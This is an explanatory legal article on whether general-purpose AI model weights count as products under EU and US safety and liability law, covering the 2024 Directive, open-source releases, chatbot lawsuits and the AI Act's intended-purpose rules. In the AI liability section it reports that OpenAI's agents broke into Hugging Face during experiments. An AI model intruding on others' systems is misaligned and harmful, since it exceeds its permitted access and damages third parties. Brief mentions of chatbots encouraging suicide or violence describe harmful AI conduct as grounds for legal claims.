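# Do General-Purpose AI Model Weights Fit Product Safety Law?

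## Model weights and the assumptions of product safety law

Product safety law governs what a company may sell, what an authority may do about a good that turns out to be dangerous, and who pays when someone gets hurt. Most of it developed around goods such as kettles, ladders and cars, whose makers could name their purpose in advance. A general-purpose AI model has no single purpose. The same model can draft a contract, tutor a child, write malicious code and summarise a patient's notes, and other companies build it into products that its developer has never heard of. From 9 December 2026, EU law treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker can owe compensation without having been careless. How well the older concepts suit a model depends a good deal on what a model physically is.

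### One file, many products

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long chain of multiplications and additions that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as the next word of an answer. The weights are the learned numbers in that chain. They start out random. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this an enormous number of times and saves the resulting weights in a file. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 16 gigabytes, which a good laptop can handle, while the largest models need racks of specialised chips.

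A file of model weights does nothing until someone loads it into software that runs the calculations. The model's abilities are spread across the numbers in the file, which has no list of rules for medical advice or chemistry that an inspector could read. People find out what the model can do mostly by running it.

Several firms may help turn the file into something a customer uses. One writes instructions that the model receives before every question, such as to discuss only train tickets. Another connects the model to a search engine or a payment system. A third may fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on the firm's own examples, which alters the weights and produces a new file. A ticket assistant, a coding tool and a companion app can all run on identical weights.

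The developer's options after release depend on where the weights file is kept. A hosted model stays on the provider's servers, and users send and receive text through an app or programming interface. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the file for anyone to download, run and alter.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect the weights | The provider and any outsiders it admits | Anyone |
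| Who can change the model | The provider; customers only as far as its tools allow | Anyone with the skill and the chips |
| Who can see how people use it | The provider | Whoever runs each copy |
| Who can stop its use | The provider, for everyone at once | Each holder, for that holder's own copies |

In practice the columns overlap a little. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights. Cloud companies also host published weights, so someone using an open-weight model may depend on a firm that can cut off access, though they can switch hosts or download the weights. Developers often attach a licence that forbids certain uses. A breach gives the developer grounds to sue, but the licence does not disable the user's copy.

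### A kettle that overheats

Two branches of law deal with dangerous goods, and people often confuse them. Suppose a kettle's thermostat sticks, and the kettle boils dry, scorches the worktop and burns its owner's hand.

Product safety regulation is the branch of this law that public authorities enforce. The EU's general law for consumer goods is the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024. It requires products to be safe and fills the gaps left by rules for particular goods, such as those for electrical appliances. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 plays a similar role and set up the Consumer Product Safety Commission. If a type of kettle is dangerous, authorities under these laws can stop further sales or have the maker recall the kettles already sold, even before anyone is burned. A recall order does not compensate owners for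 damage a kettle has already caused, such as a burned worktop.

The owner needs product liability, the private branch, for that. The EU has had common rules on it since a directive of 1985, which the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the "2024 Directive", now replaces. Under both, the owner must prove that the kettle was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she need not show that the maker was careless. She can claim for her burn and the damaged worktop, but not for the kettle itself. Welingelichte Kringen's *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026), a Dutch consumer guide, uses a similar example and refers the owner of a merely broken appliance to the shop and its warranty. It also notes that the old €500 threshold for property damage disappears. A café owner cannot claim under the 2024 Directive for damage to a worktop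 used only for the business. The United States has no single federal statute on product liability. The law there is mostly state law, which judges developed case by case.

Product safety law can affect liability claims. If the owner of a kettle shows that it did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered, the court must presume a defect unless the maker rebuts it. The court also weighs any recall among other circumstances. Where regulators have not yet made a safety rule for a product, the claimant cannot show a breach and must prove the defect some other way.

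Both branches run smoothly for the kettle because it meets six assumptions:

1. It is a product, a movable thing that someone supplies.
2. It has a stated purpose, which is to boil water.
3. The maker can foresee how people will use it, including the careless ways, such as switching it on empty.
4. An expert can identify its defects. An engineer opens the kettle, finds the stuck thermostat and compares it with one that works.
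5. It has an identifiable maker, whose control over it ends at the sale.
6. The maker can get it back. Batch numbers and shop records help to trace the owners, and an owner who returns the kettle no longer has it.

Each of these assumptions should be tested separately on model weights, and the results will sometimes differ between hosted and open-weight models. EU lawmakers have already loosened two of them. The 2024 Directive counts software as a product, although whether weights alone are software is a separate legal question. It also extends the manufacturer's responsibility beyond the sale. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) lists among the Directive's main changes that manufacturers are liable for defects that arise while a product is still under their control, for example because of a missing security update.

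### The start date and the national laws

The 2024 Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), until a corrigendum corrected it on 7 May 2026. The 1985 directive still governs products placed on the market before 9 December, so under the original wording neither directive would have covered a product first placed on the market on 9 December itself.

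The European Parliament and Council define placing on the market as the first supply of a product on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. This works well enough for kettles, because each unit has its own first supply, and two from the same production line can fall on either side of the cutoff date between the old and new law. The definition is harder to apply to model weights. A developer might publish a model in November 2026 and a user might download it the following spring. The old law governs if the product is that version of the model, but the new law may govern if every copy is a product. The answer also affects how long claims can be brought, since the right to compensation normally lapses ten years after the product is placed on the market (25 years where an injury was slow to appear).

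A directive does not apply by itself. Each of the 27 member states has to write it into national law, in this case by 9 December 2026, and many are late. At least four have finished:

- Hungary's parliament adopted its law on 16 December 2025.
- Lithuania followed on 25 June 2026.
- Croatia followed on 7 July 2026.
- Germany's Bundestag passed its law on 8 October, and promulgation came on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small software firms in Austria.

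The first three dates come from Reed Smith, which in August 2026 also counted twelve states with drafts (including Germany), seven at an early stage, and five with no known public movement (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain). More states may have finished since then. The Dutch bill, set out in the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2026), was among those furthest along in August. Austria was further behind, as its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament only on 23 October, and Januschewsky could find no government bill as of 4 December.

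The EU Court of Justice has long held that a directive cannot, by itself, impose duties on a private company. Someone in Austria injured by a faulty program in January 2027 would therefore still have to base a claim on the Austrian act of 1988 if parliament had not replaced it. They would have to ask the court to read that act in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows, and the old argument over whether software is a product could return. Januschewsky advises software firms to prepare as if the new law already applied, which seems sensible because the Directive leaves states little freedom over the content of their national laws.

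Member states have some discretion, most clearly over the development risk defence, which frees a maker from liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Freeman and colleagues report that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and several others are keeping the defence, while Finland's draft does not include it. The difference hardly matters for most kettles. But for a model whose abilities people discover by running it, often months after release, the same failure could lead to compensation in Finland and none in Germany.

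### The dispute over an AI liability law

The European Commission proposed the 2024 Directive in 2022 alongside an AI Liability Directive, which was meant for claims under national law in which the victim argues that someone was at fault. The AI Liability Directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

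On 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over the directive's withdrawal in a plenary debate of the European Parliament. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. People call such a charger junk and hold its manufacturer liable, she argued, and she wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of models. The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, the EU's general AI law, which has separate rules for general-purpose models. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology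 policy, repeatedly called the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents at a summit in Dublin earlier that month.

Kokalari's argument is good as far as prevention goes. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and to fine them. But fines don't compensate victims, just as the recall order didn't compensate the owner of the worktop. The charger comparison also has a weakness, because the 2024 Directive already provides a remedy for that kind of accident. If defective AI software burns down a consumer's kitchen, the consumer can claim without proving fault, and the withdrawn proposal would have added little.

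In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a large online library of AI models. Hugging Face could not claim under the 2024 Directive, because only natural persons can. The Directive also excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, and financial loss that does not result from injury, damaged property or lost private data. A developer also escapes liability if it proves that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, which may well be true of a model still being tested. A business in that position has to rely on national fault-based law, where the AI Liability Directive would have eased the burden of proof. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that several members of the European Parliament recognise that neither the public nor European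 businesses are fully protected when a developer's experiments go wrong.

Axel Voss, one of the members Uuk named, belongs to the same centre-right group as Kokalari, so the split does not strictly follow party lines. Some in the industry also support some form of liability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc reports. In the Dutch parliament, Dassen put forward a motion on 9 November about a legal framework for harm from AI models (*Motie van het lid Dassen over een juridisch kader voor de aansprakelijkheid*, 2026).

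## Whether a set of weights is a product

Nobody disputes that a kettle is a product. Under EU law, the case for treating a file of model weights the same way takes three steps:

1. Software is a product, however the supplier delivers it.
2. Weights are software.
3. Weights are therefore a product.

Article 4(1) of the EU's 2024 Directive defines a product as any movable and expressly includes software, along with electricity, raw materials and digital manufacturing files. Recital 13, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles, makes clear that a program is a product whether it sits on the user's device, runs in the cloud or comes as an online subscription. The recital's examples include AI systems.

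A hosted model comes with everything it needs to run, so the second step is fairly simple. In an open-weight release, the developer may publish little more than the weights, and a court would then have to decide whether a file of numbers is software.

### Are weights software?

The Directive does not define software. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) says the drafters left out a definition on purpose. The institute published drafts and comments while the Directive was being prepared. The Cyber Resilience Act, a related law on cybersecurity, describes software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code. Weights fit that description awkwardly because programmers write code as instructions, whereas weights are numbers produced by training.

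Recital 13 gives a developer two arguments that weights fall outside the Directive. First, the recital names AI systems and their providers but never AI models, which EU law treats as distinct from systems. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* reproduces the Act's definition, which describes a general-purpose model as something that firms can integrate into many downstream systems. On that view, the product is the system built with the model, not the model itself. Second, the recital excludes information from product liability, including the content of media files and e-books and "the mere source code of software". A developer could say that a weights file is just content, a long table of numbers that does nothing until a separate program loads it.

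Needing a separate program to run doesn't stop weights from being software. A phone app needs an operating system and an operating system needs a processor, yet the recital lists both as software. The word "mere" presumably limits the exclusion of source code to code as text, such as a listing in a textbook. Programs in some popular languages, such as Python, run directly from their source code, and it would be strange if they were not software. People read an e-book or a listing, and any harm comes from what they learn. They almost always download weights to run them, and the recital's stated reason for covering software is that it can cause damage "through its execution".

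The Directive counts digital manufacturing files as products. These files, such as the design for a 3D-printed bicycle part, contain the information a machine needs to make a physical object. Like a weights file, a design file does nothing until a machine reads it, so a file can be a product even if it needs a machine, though this doesn't show that weights are software. The definition of a manufacturing file also covers only files for producing a tangible item, and a language model produces text. Recital 16 presents manufacturing files as an exception to the rule that digital files as such are not products, so a developer could reply that lawmakers made one exception and chose not to make another.

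Many claims may not depend on whether weights are a product, because the Directive defines a component widely, as any item, tangible or intangible, that someone integrates into a product or connects with one. Once a firm has built weights into an app, they fit that definition whether or not they are software, and the app's maker is liable for the whole app, including the weights (the section on models built into other products discusses when the developer of the weights is also liable). The difficult case is a person who downloads bare weights, runs them at home with free software from another source and gets hurt. Nobody supplied her with a finished product, so her claim may depend on whether the weights themselves are a product.

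A claimant would probably succeed in arguing that the weights are a product. Article 4(1) contains no exception for information, and although EU courts use recitals to interpret an article, a recital cannot override it. The European Law Institute reads "software" as covering any AI. Treating weights as information would also have an odd result, since the same weights would be part of a product when a company hosts them but not when a user downloads them, even though recital 13 makes the mode of supply irrelevant. Still, only the EU Court of Justice can settle the matter.

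### Software as a tool and software behind a service

Hosted models raise a different problem because the Directive covers software supplied as a service, but recital 17 excludes services as such. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers could be supplying software to the user or using its own software to serve a customer.

The European Law Institute took up this question because families and users in the United States have filed thousands of lawsuits against social media and chatbot companies. It expects similar claims in Europe. Its tentative answer is that a company supplies a product when it releases software for others to use, as a dealer does when selling a car, and provides a service when it uses the software itself to do something for a customer, as a taxi firm does with its cars. It reasons that a maker who hands over a finished thing can check it for defects before anyone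 uses it.

The institute proposes four criteria for identifying the user:

- who chose this particular software for the task instead of some other means
- who decides when and how often it runs
- who enters the prompts, commands or other data
- who is mainly responsible for checking what comes out

In one of its illustrations, a lonely person uses a companion chatbot for company and advice. The chatbot strongly suggests suicide, and the person attempts it and is severely injured. The chatbot is a product because the person chose it, opened it, typed the messages and read the replies. In another illustration, a hospital uses a medical AI to look for cancer, and the AI wrongly clears a patient's tissue. The AI is a product if the patient sues its developer, but if the patient sues the hospital, the hospital's interpretation of the result is a service.

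The criteria work well for most current uses of general-purpose models. A rail company that builds a ticket assistant on a hosted model chooses the model and writes its instructions, so the developer has supplied the company with a product. Passengers then use the assistant as their own tool. A bank that runs a model in the background to sort loan applications, by contrast, is providing a service. Running downloaded weights on a home computer meets all four criteria more clearly than using a chatbot does, because the developer takes no part in the use. An open-weight release may be hard to classify as software, but it is clearly not a service.

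AI agents are harder to classify. A user might ask an agent to reorganise a folder of documents overnight. The user chose the tool and set the task, but the agent decides when to act and writes most of its own commands. If the provider's monitoring software reviews each action before it takes effect, the provider is also doing some of the checking. The institute does not rank its criteria, and a court could weigh them either way.

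Even if a court calls the offering a service, the claimant may still have a product liability claim. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish hospital used a defective fluid that another hospital under the same authority had made. The Court of Justice applied the product rules to the fluid even though the authority had never sold it and the patient was receiving a medical service. By the same logic, a company that builds a model and uses it to run a service might be liable as the model's manufacturer. The European Law Institute isn't sure that the Court would extend this reasoning to cases where software and service are closely interwoven. It also suggests that the online part of an offering might count as a component of the customer's app, but concedes that this may be too far-fetched.

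### Bad advice in print and from a model

A model's output is mostly words, and the Court of Justice has held that words in a newspaper are not a defective product. In *Krone*, decided in 2021 under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and injured her skin. The Court refused to apply product liability because the newspaper she had bought was only the medium for the advice.

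The European Law Institute adapts the story to a social media platform with its own AI. It considers three versions:

- A user posts a horseradish recipe with the wrong time, and the AI shows it to someone unchanged. The platform has merely displayed information, as a newspaper does, and *Krone* protects it.
- The AI writes the recipe itself, from several sources, and gets the time wrong. What the software does has now caused the injury, so *Krone* does not apply.
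- The platform has many correct recipes, but a fault in its training makes the AI pick the one with the longest time. The selection is the software's own work, and *Krone* again gives no protection.

On this approach, most answers from a language model fall outside *Krone*, because the model generates them. A chatbot with a search tool is less straightforward. If it quotes a faulty recipe from a website word for word, the provider can argue that it only displayed the text. If it paraphrases the recipe, it has generated new text containing the same mistake. It seems odd for liability to depend on whether the chatbot quotes or paraphrases. The institute's third version reduces the problem somewhat, since a provider could also be liable for how the software chose what to quote. Whether a wrong answer is a defect is a separate test.

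### Free and open-source releases

Even if weights are a product, many releases fall outside the Directive. Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, to avoid hampering research and innovation (recital 14).

The recital describes such software as having openly shared source code and as free for anyone to use, modify and redistribute. It isn't obvious what the source code of a model is. It could be the training program and the training data, which many developers of open-weight models don't release. It could also be the weights, since those are what people change when they fine-tune a model. The answer makes little difference, because the Directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service, and both require a commercial activity. A release made outside any commercial activity isn't covered, even if its licence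 isn't open source.

The test is whether the activity is commercial, and supplying a product for free can still be commercial. Recital 26 gives the example of products that a company hands out in a sponsoring campaign. Under recital 14, uploading software to an open repository doesn't count as supplying it on the market unless it happens in the course of a commercial activity, and releases by non-profits normally don't count either. Asking for personal data in return makes the supply commercial, unless the data are used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

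The AI Act also has an open-source exemption, but it covers only some administrative duties and doesn't affect compensation for injured people. Providers of exempt general-purpose models don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, supply information to firms that build on the model or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative inside it. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption excludes models with systemic risk, a category for the most advanced or influential models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (elementary computer calculations).

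The European Commission (2025) set out in its July guidelines what a provider must do to qualify for the exemption. The provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, which avoids the question about source code. The licence must let anyone use, modify and pass on the model. It may include proportionate safety restrictions but not a ban on commercial use. The provider must not monetise the model, for example by charging businesses while academics use it free, or by offering it only on its own website alongside paid advertisements. The provider may sell optional support.

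The two laws give different results for five typical releases:

| Release | 2024 Directive | AI Act exemption |
|---|---|---|
| A university publishes a research model for free | Probably excluded | Rarely needed, because a non-commercial release is not placed on the market |
| A company that sells cloud services publishes a model for free | Probably covered | Available if customers need not buy anything |
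| A developer publishes a model but charges users above a certain size | Covered | Not available |
| A firm sells access to weights that anyone can also download | The paid service is covered | Still available for the downloadable weights |
| A hobbyist shares a fine-tuned copy for free | Probably excluded | Rarely needed, because the hobbyist seldom counts as a provider |

The table assumes that none of the models has systemic risk.

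Recital 26 treats products made for a publicly funded service as economic in character. If the university's hospital used the model to read patients' scans, the hospital could therefore be putting a product into service, although the same file on a public repository would still be excluded.

The cloud company is the most disputable case. It can cite recital 14 and say that it merely uploaded a file to an open repository. An injured person would answer that free models attract developers who later rent the company's servers, so the release has a business purpose. The AI Act may help the injured person, because its documentation duties apply only to providers that place a model on the market, which requires a commercial activity under the Act as it does under the Directive. A company that claims the open-source exemption has in effect accepted that its release was commercial, and would find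 this awkward to deny in a liability case. The Commission's guidelines also list a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market, though they call for a case-by-case assessment.

Charging large users settles the matter for that developer, because the model is no longer free for everyone to use and the developer is supplying it for a price, at least to some. The Commission treats such a licence both as not open source and as a form of monetisation.

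Paid hosting is the clearest example of software supplied as a service. If the firm builds an application on the university's free weights, recital 15 allows the firm to be held liable for a defect in those weights, but not the university, because it never placed them on the market. Someone hurt by the paid application can therefore sue the firm, but someone hurt by the same weights after downloading them from the university has no company to sue, at least under the Directive.

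The Directive doesn't cover the hobbyist, for similar reasons. A person who substantially modifies a product is liable as a manufacturer only if they then supply it commercially or put it into service. The AI Act probably doesn't cover the hobbyist either, because the Commission's rough threshold for becoming the provider of a modified model is a modification that uses a third of the computing power used to train the original.

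The exclusion depends on the supplier's business and has little to do with how dangerous the weights are. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests may create far more risk than the company that released it, yet victims would have to prove fault under national law. That burden may be justified because it keeps volunteers out of court. But lawmakers had ordinary open-source programs in mind, which rarely give strangers a new ability to do harm.

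### The position in the United States

American law on products started with physical goods. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of case law called Restatements, which state courts often adopt. Its second Restatement of tort law gives examples of products such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Section 19 of the third, from 1998, defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, qualify if the way they are distributed and used is sufficiently similar to that of tangible property. The institute left software to the courts because there were too few cases to summarise.

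Courts have usually refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. They have rejected claims over role-playing books and video games that had allegedly led players to kill or harm someone. They have disagreed about whether apps and social media platforms are products; in those cases, plaintiffs often object to how the software works and not only to what it shows.

The same dispute arose over a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had formed an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that it offered a service. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let the product liability claims proceed. It held that Character.AI was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included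 the lack of age checks or a way to report problems, and the decision to give the characters human mannerisms. The court reasoned that the conversations may have harmed the boy, but were possible only because of those design choices. It also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech.

The case never reached an appeal court. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in principle to settle it along with other families' lawsuits. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings, and the companies did not disclose the terms. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

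*Garcia* is therefore one trial court's reading of Florida law, made before the court had heard the evidence. It would also be of limited help to someone injured by downloaded weights. A bare weights file has no sign-up page that could check ages and no button for reporting a conversation. Without an app, a claimant would mostly be complaining about what the model writes, and the court excluded ideas and expressions from the product claim. A claimant could argue that training a model to sound human is also a design choice, but the court was ruling on an app and did not address weights on their own.

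The American Law Institute is working on the problem in its project *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, which covers bodily injury and property damage. In June 2026, advisers discussed a preliminary draft that addresses the line between products and services. The institute shares its drafts only with members and project participants. But Mark Geistfeld, the New York University professor who leads the project, described its approach in spring 2026 in a podcast interview, Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026).

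Geistfeld argues that tangibility mattered because a manufacturer's safety decisions are "baked into" a physical product, so a court can judge the product without judging how the manufacturer behaved. Weights seem to fit this reasoning fairly well. The developer's training choices are fixed in the file, and an expert can test a copy years later without knowing anything about the developer's conduct. A hosted model that the provider keeps changing is harder to examine this way, unless the provider has kept the version that caused the harm.

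But Geistfeld also sees a difficulty in how courts approached the early social media cases. They treated complaints about content as complaints about a service, and complaints about how a platform delivers content as complaints about a product. Everything an AI model produces is information, so under that approach the product claim could disappear entirely. The project needs a theory of which kinds of information belong under product liability. Its advisers received the first attempt "lukewarmly", and the drafters rewrote it before the June meeting. Geistfeld expects the full project to take about ten years, although courts may cite the drafts much sooner.

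In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, his fellow drafter, Ramakrishnan, prefers to rely mainly on negligence, the ordinary law of carelessness. He argues that negligence suits models with so many uses because it is more flexible than product liability and takes more account of benefits to other people. He says the scope of product liability is limited in some situations, including the open-source release of weights and a developer's internal use of a model. He would also borrow a rule from product liability so that, if a model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety, the claimant could go before a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. With that change, an American claimant would lose less if a court decided that weights were not a product.

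Legislators could declare that models are products. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, is meant to do this because courts have reached inconsistent results. It would cover only general-purpose models that took 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations to train and could cause death, serious injury or disruption of critical infrastructure if left uncontrolled. The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill from September 2025, describes AI systems as products in its findings. Like recital 13 in the EU, that finding refers to systems, so the status of bare weights is less clear.

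The rules discussed so far concern compensation. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order recalls, but it has powers only over a "consumer product". The Consumer Product Safety Act defines this broadly as an article, or a component part of one, that someone produces or distributes for sale to consumers or for their personal use. A talking toy with a model inside is plainly an article, and the Commission could act against the toy if the model made it dangerous. It is doubtful whether a weights file on its own is an article. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade statute meant material things and did not include digital files sent over the internet. That ruling is not binding under the Consumer Product Safety Act, which is a different statute, but its reasoning would apply easily there. The files in that case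 were digital models of teeth for 3D printing, which the 2024 Directive would count as products.

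## Intended purpose when the maker names no single use

Once something counts as a product, the next step under many EU safety rules is to establish what it is for. The legal term for this is intended purpose. Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines it as the use for which the provider intends an AI system, including the specific context and conditions of use, as the provider specifies them in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. A provider therefore largely sets the intended purpose by what it writes. What the system can do is not part of the definition, and neither is what buyers end up doing with it. (A use outside the intended purpose may still count as reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is a separate concept.)

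A kettle maker states its product's intended purpose by printing "kettle" on the box, but a general-purpose model can do thousands of jobs, too many for its provider to cover in any manual.

### What a stated purpose decides

Under EU product law, the rules for an object can depend on its purpose. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, give the example of geotextiles, permeable synthetic fabrics that builders use to drain or reinforce ground. Manufacturers have to follow one European standard if they sell the fabric for roads and another if they sell it for dams. Purpose can also decide whether a product is good enough. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony because it was two centimetres too tall for the competitions the buyer wanted it for.

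The AI Act works in much the same way. Its strictest rules for systems on the market apply to high-risk systems, and a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product covered by EU laws on particular goods, such as toys or medical devices, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party safety assessment. Or its provider can intend it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including recruitment, education, credit and border control.

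Purpose then shapes most of the duties that follow. An employer could rank job applicants with a program sold for that task or with a general-purpose chatbot, but the two providers would be in very different positions:

| What the provider must settle | Program sold to rank applicants | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Risk class | High-risk, because Annex III lists recruitment | Depends on how the provider describes it |
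| Training data | Must suit the people who apply for such jobs | No particular group to match |
| Tests | Thresholds for accuracy and bias in ranking, set in advance | No single task to set a threshold for |
| Instructions | What a ranking means and when not to rely on it | General advice, or guidance on a few chosen uses |
| Storage of logs | As long as suits hiring decisions, and at least six months | No obvious period beyond the minimum |

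The employer has duties too. It must use a high-risk system according to the instructions, which is hard if the instructions never mention hiring.

### The square-peg argument

Boine and Rolnick, writing while the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, said that applying this scheme to general-purpose AI was like fitting "a square peg into a round hole". They trace the problem to the kind of AI that was in the news when the Commission planned the law, especially scoring tools such as COMPAS, which American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. COMPAS did only this, using about half a dozen variables. The Commission's proposal still assumed that every system had a particular purpose, although GPT-3, a language model without one, had come out ten months earlier, in June 2020.

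Their argument can be put in three steps:

1. EU product law assesses a product's risk relative to its intended purpose.
2. A general-purpose model has no intended purpose.
3. EU product law therefore cannot assess the model's risk in this way.

The first step of the argument is true of the AI Act's high-risk rules but not of all product safety law. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, a consumer product has to be safe in normal and reasonably foreseeable use, whatever purpose its maker states. Some dangers of a language model also have little to do with its purpose. Boine and Rolnick mention that ChatGPT falsely accused an American radio host of embezzlement, and that the companion app Replika encouraged a man who planned to kill the Queen of England. Neither case involved an Annex III use. An authority could test how readily a model invents accusations or encourages violence without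 first establishing the model's purpose. The argument is a good objection to relying on purpose alone, but it doesn't show that nobody can assess a general-purpose model. The final AI Act added separate rules for such models that depend partly on capability.

Whether a general-purpose model has an intended purpose depends on whether one looks at its training or its paperwork. Developers train a language model to predict text, and it picks up abilities that nobody planned. GPT-4 could play chess, though badly, without OpenAI having trained it to. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, concluded from this in its November 2021 draft of the Act that general-purpose systems had no intended purpose. Under that draft, placing one on the market would therefore not trigger any of the Act's requirements.

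But the legal definition depends on what the provider says, and many providers advertise their models for coding, customer service or office work. Developers of open-weight models often do something similar. Meta's documentation for Llama 3.1, for example, describes the model as intended for commercial and research use in several languages, and some versions as intended for assistant-like chat. That is a purpose, although it is too broad to determine what to test. The second step is literally true only of bare weights, because Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose of an AI system, and weights are not a system until someone adds the software to run them.

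Boine and Rolnick argue that a provider could not assess its model for every purpose, because there are too many possible uses and because some duties apply at the design stage, before the provider knows who the system will be used on. One such duty is to choose training data that represent those people.

Performance is also harder to measure when a model has no single use. To test a model built for one task, evaluators usually hold back some examples with known answers and count how many the model gets right. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a test has an obvious target and a limited range of inputs, and that other evaluators can repeat it. For a general-purpose model, evaluators resort to benchmarks of broad abilities such as reasoning, whose scores are often a poor guide to how well the model will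 do a particular job. Wang and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should regulate uses and their effects rather than models as such.

These are strong reasons to think that no provider can test every use. But a provider could pick ten uses, test the model for each, and market it only for those. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on the model also has a definite purpose, and could test the tool on real job applications.

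Boine and Rolnick doubted that users would manage this. Many users of high-risk systems are schools, courts and emergency services with small budgets. They would need to know what data the model was trained on and would often have to fine-tune it. They might instead ignore the rules or avoid general-purpose AI in sensitive work. That concern is reasonable, although a school can compare a finished model's marking with its teachers' without seeing the training data.

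So the method can work for a general-purpose model, but only for purposes that somebody has named. This gives providers an incentive to advertise their models for everything without naming any specific purpose.

### Broad marketing under paragraph 12

The Council's May 2022 draft of the Act would have required providers of general-purpose systems that might have high-risk uses to meet most of the high-risk requirements, unless they explicitly excluded those uses in the instructions or accompanying information. Boine and Rolnick expected providers to avoid these requirements by simply adding the exclusion to their terms of use.

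The Commission has now tried to prevent this in draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. It published the draft on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline, as Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Paragraph 12 of the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers general-purpose systems. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. Under the draft, this applies above all to high-risk uses that the system's abilities make "feasible and reasonably foreseeable".

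The provider has to describe any limits on use "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials, from contracts and usage policies to advertisements. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or overall presentation promote that use.

Suppose three companies sell nearly identical chatbots:

- The first advertises its chatbot for "any task in your business" and never mentions hiring. Its chatbot is high-risk.
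- The second uses the same slogan, and its terms forbid customers to use the chatbot for hiring decisions. But its website features a retailer that used the chatbot to shortlist applicants. Its chatbot is also high-risk.
- The third sells its chatbot as a writing assistant. Its terms, manual and advertisements all rule out the Annex III uses, and none of its examples suggests otherwise. Its chatbot is probably not high-risk.

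The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the paragraph as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It notes that many providers' marketing explicitly mentions human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which relate to Annex III. Freshfields, in *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), is a little more cautious, saying that the intended purpose of such a system "may potentially" include high-risk uses.

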